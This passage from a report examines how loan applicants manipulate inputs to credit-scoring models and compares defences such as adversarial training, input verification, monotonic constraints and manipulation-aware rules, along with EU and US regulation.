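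Djilani and colleagues adapted adversarial training to tabular foundation models. They divided the labelled examples that the model uses as context into five parts and attacked selected loans in one part while the model used the other four. They put the altered loans back with their original labels and moved to the next part, for up to 20 passes. Each attack started from the original loan, so repeated changes could not accumulate past the limit.

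The table compares this method with ordinary adversarial training of other networks. The figures are the percentage of defaulted LCLD loans that each model classified correctly, and the attack is CAA with full access.

| Model | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Defended, no attack | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 (altered context) | 59.7 | 9.0 | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| TabICL (altered context) | 59.6 | 10.2 | 60.3 | 39.6 |
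| TabTransformer | 70.2 | 5.6 | 74.5 | 69.9 |
| RLN | 68.1 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.1 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 10.2 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 16.7 | 13.4 |

The paper's introduction gives 9.9 percent instead of 9.0 for the undefended TabPFNv2, a minor discrepancy. It also gives 81.5 percent for an adversarially trained STG, but the detailed results give 13.4 percent and show that the training made STG miss most defaulters even without an attack. The 81.5 percent may refer to a different measure or version of the model, so it isn't a reliable benchmark for the foundation models.

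The table also leaves out borrowers who repaid, so a model that refused everyone would score 100 percent. Some of TabTransformer's improvement could therefore come from refusing more good applicants. Djilani and colleagues report enough to rule this out for the foundation models. On unaltered loans, TabPFNv2's ROC AUC fell only from 0.712 to 0.710, and the share of flagged loans that defaulted fell from 33.9 to 33.4 percent.

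Altering the context worked much better than adjusting TabPFNv2's internal weights, which raised its accuracy under attack to only 12.0 percent. The choice of attack used in training mattered just as much. When the researchers altered the context with CAPGD alone, the model classified only 14.7 percent of the loans correctly under CAA, a stronger attack.

### When the attack differs from the training

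A lender can't know in advance which changes applicants will make, so *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* trained models against one kind of attack and tested them against others. Each training set was 80 percent unaltered loans and 20 percent altered ones. The study's random noise pushes some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps categories such as loan purpose. The table shows the transformer's ROC AUC.

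| Training data | No attack | One-step gradient attack | DeepFool | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With one-step attack | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With 40-step attack | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With random noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With a mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

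Training against one gradient attack protected the transformer almost equally well against the other, but did nothing against random noise. Training on noise didn't help against gradient attacks either. Training on the mixture gave the transformer and the neural network the most balanced protection, but it didn't help logistic regression against noise. The general pattern was the same on loans from Prosper.

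The values near 0.98 look too high, because they mean that the model detected manipulated defaulters more easily than honest ones. The researchers attribute this to the gradient attacks shifting mutable features by a fixed amount, which the model learns to detect. Only defaulters' records were shifted, so the shift marked them as defaulters.

After training on the one-step attack, the logistic regression model caught 71.0 percent of unaltered defaulters but 86.8 percent of altered ones. A gradient attack planned on this model could only have made defaulters look safer, so the altered test records must have come from an attack on a different model, presumably the one trained on unaltered loans. The experiment therefore tests the retrained model against someone who knows the lender's old model but not its new one. Such a person is closer to an outsider than the paper's description of full access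 suggests, but an outsider's changes would probably not show the same fixed shift.

DeepFool's minimal changes leave a less obvious pattern. Training on the mixture raised the share of defaulters that the transformer caught under DeepFool attacks from 50.5 to 75.6 percent. This increase is probably a better measure of the benefit of training than the AUC of 0.979.

The training did little harm to the three models' performance on unaltered loans. Training on the one-step attack increased the transformer's accuracy on these loans from 82.4 to 84.6 percent, but the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.9 to 68.4 percent. The model had become more lenient, which raises accuracy when most borrowers repay. A lender that retrained its model this way would need to reset the cutoff.

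### Switching between two models

A lender can also keep its ordinary model and use a robust one only for suspicious applications. *Explaining to defend* (Straus, Andreev and colleagues, 2025) tested this on neural networks for peer-to-peer lending. The system uses SHAP values to detect altered records and sends those records to an adversarially trained model. It was as robust under attack as using the adversarially trained model for everyone, and its ROC AUC on unaltered data was 0.054 higher.

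The improvement shows that adversarial training had considerably reduced this model's accuracy. In the other Twente study, adversarial training lowered the models' AUC on unaltered Lending Club loans by at most about 0.006, and a lender whose model loses so little has less reason to add a switch.

False alarms do less harm here than in ordinary fraud detection, because an honest applicant who is flagged still gets a decision from a reasonable model. But the switch protects the lender only if the system detects the manipulation. In the experiments on anomaly detectors, SHAP checks missed most of the successful attacks on intensive care records. An attacker who knew about the switch could also look for changes that leave the SHAP values looking normal.

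### Why full access is an imperfect test

Researchers have tested these defences mostly against attackers with more access than an outsider has. Zeng and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the network, and Djilani and colleagues also revealed the context. Djilani and colleagues expect their defence to work better against weaker attackers, which is reasonable because someone with full access can make any change to an application that an outsider can.

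An attack with full access to the model doesn't always find the most damaging change. In Djilani and colleagues' transfer tests, the random forest did worse against changes planned on a neural network than under direct attack. A lender should therefore also test a defended model against changes planned on several surrogate models.

A model's resistance also depends on the size of the changes. A model trained to resist an income increase of about $6,200, the limit in Zeng and colleagues' test, may not resist one of $20,000. Outsiders know less than the attackers in these experiments, but they aren't limited to small lies.

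A defence probably helps a lender that keeps its model hidden less than the tables suggest. XGBoost correctly classified 10.3 percent of defaulted loans when attackers had full access to the model, and an average of 30.7 percent when they used surrogate models to choose their changes. A defence that raised both figures to 60 percent would gain about 50 percentage points against an attacker with full access but only about 29 against an outsider.

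### Relying less on features that are cheap to change

The simplest redesign is to drop inputs that applicants can easily change, or give them less weight. Zeng and colleagues' results support this in principle, since few attacks succeeded on the online card transactions, where few features were both changeable and predictive.

How much accuracy a model loses depends on what the lender removes. The Federal Reserve's model lost almost no accuracy without authorised-user accounts, but the contest models lost much more without the features that attackers could alter.

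Giving less weight to stated income can hurt people with thin credit files even when the model's average accuracy hardly changes. A lender can judge an applicant with 20 years of bureau history without it, but for someone with one small account, stated income may be the main evidence of an ability to repay. The Twente paper cites a Federal Reserve figure that about 11 percent of US adults have no credit record or no score, with Black and Hispanic communities disproportionately affected. A lender that used only bureau data would struggle to assess people without a record or score.

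### Verifying inputs before scoring

The lender can replace an applicant's stated income with a figure from a payroll company or bank, so that lying about income doesn't change the score. The lender then doesn't need to reduce the model's weight on income, and applicants who really earn $80,000 still benefit fully from it.

Verification takes money and time. Suppose a check costs $20, one applicant in 100 would otherwise get a loan by overstating their income, and each such loan loses the lender $3,000. Checking everyone costs $20 per application and saves up to $30. If applicants can't believably overstate their income by more than $20,000, a lie adds at most 20 points in the invented model, so only applicants who score 660 to 679 could have been approved because of one. If these applicants make up a quarter of the total, checking only them costs $5 per application and prevents the same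 wrong approvals.

This shortcut wouldn't catch people who qualify anyway but exaggerate their income to borrow more, as many low-documentation mortgage borrowers seem to have done. Applicants who learned that the checks stop at 679 could also tell bigger lies to score above it. Randomly checking some applicants with higher scores would reduce both problems.

Some honest applicants can't provide the evidence a lender asks for. Cash workers may have no payroll record, and the self-employed may have irregular deposits. The World Bank counted more than 1.4 billion adults without a bank account in 2022, so a lender that accepts only bank data would exclude them. The lender could offer these applicants a smaller loan first, or accept other evidence after a manual review, which costs more.

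### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint prevents the score from moving in the wrong direction when one feature changes. For income, it requires

score with higher income ≥ score with lower income,

as long as everything else stays the same. Without this constraint, a complex model can learn accidental patterns. If a few borrowers who earned $71,000 happened to repay unusually well, an income of $71,000 might score higher than $80,000. An outsider with a good surrogate could exploit such a pattern, and the constraint removes it.

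The constraint doesn't stop people from overstating their income. It guarantees that a higher figure never lowers the model's score, which makes the rule easier to guess. It mainly protects lenders against unusual changes found by a computer search, which real applicants seldom seem to use. None of the three benchmark studies tests the constraint, so this assessment is based on how it works, not on measured results.

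A stricter constraint, that an extra transaction can never raise the score, would make models that use transaction histories immune to padding. But a new salary payment couldn't raise the score either, and customers with short histories couldn't improve their scores by building up a record.

Requiring a score to move in only one direction as an input rises makes the model less accurate if the real relationship changes direction. In the Federal Reserve sample, people who owed nothing on their cards had slightly lower average scores than people who used less than a quarter of their limits. If their default risk followed the same pattern, a rule that lower card use can never reduce the score would misjudge some of them. If the relationship does run in one direction, the constraint may leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it by removing noise.

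### Rules that anticipate manipulation

Adversarial training usually assumes that any change within the limit costs nothing. The robust rules from strategic classification and the Kenyan experiment account for what a change costs and who will make it. A simplified version of the Kenyan cost model shows how this affects a feature's weight.

Suppose a feature has a variance of 1, and the best weight would be 1 if nobody manipulated it. A person who faces a weight of β increases the feature by β ÷ α, where α measures how hard the feature is for that person to change. Manipulation adds noise only if α varies between people. Let v be the variance of 1 ÷ α, and assume that the ability to manipulate is unrelated to both the feature and the borrower's risk. The weight that minimises the lender's squared error then satisfies

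β + 2vβ³ = 1.

With v = 0.5, the best weight is about 0.68. If the lender kept a weight of 1, the feature would explain 50 percent of the variation in risk that it would explain without manipulation. With a weight of 0.68, it explains 79 percent. The lender recovers more than half of the lost explanatory power without having to detect manipulators, but honest people's high values count for less.

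To use such a rule, a lender needs to know how hard manipulation is for different applicants. The team in Kenya had to run an experiment to find out, and the robust rule reduced the typical error only slightly when participants couldn't see the formula, though it helped more when they could. Rules like this therefore seem most useful to a lender that expects its model to leak or has to explain it.

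If a lender raises its cutoff because it expects manipulation, honest applicants have to do more to qualify, which is especially hard for those with little credit history and no savings.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats this kind of manipulation as a cybersecurity issue. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their technical safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples. A false income entered to win approval seems to fit that description, while a real repayment of card debt doesn't.

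The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't prescribe adversarial training. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws on machine-learning research to examine the difficulty of putting these requirements into practice. The conflicting results for STG illustrate one problem, since a lender could report very different levels of robustness depending on the measure it chose.

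These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. For credit assessment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Models already in use by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing a scorecard with a neural network would probably count as such a change, but it is less clear whether routine retraining would.

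US banking regulators have moved towards less prescriptive guidance. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC replaced the model risk guidance they had used since 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

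The new guidance creates no enforceable standards, and the FDIC said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). According to KPMG (2026), regulators can still criticise a bank if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance therefore doesn't require a bank to test its credit model against manipulated applications, but a bank that ignored the problem and suffered heavy losses could face criticism.

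According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance covers conventional AI models, such as gradient boosting, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It apparently would not cover a language model that reads an entire application and recommends a decision, even though applicants can influence such a model just by changing their wording. In April 2026, the agencies said they planned to request information on AI models, including generative ones.
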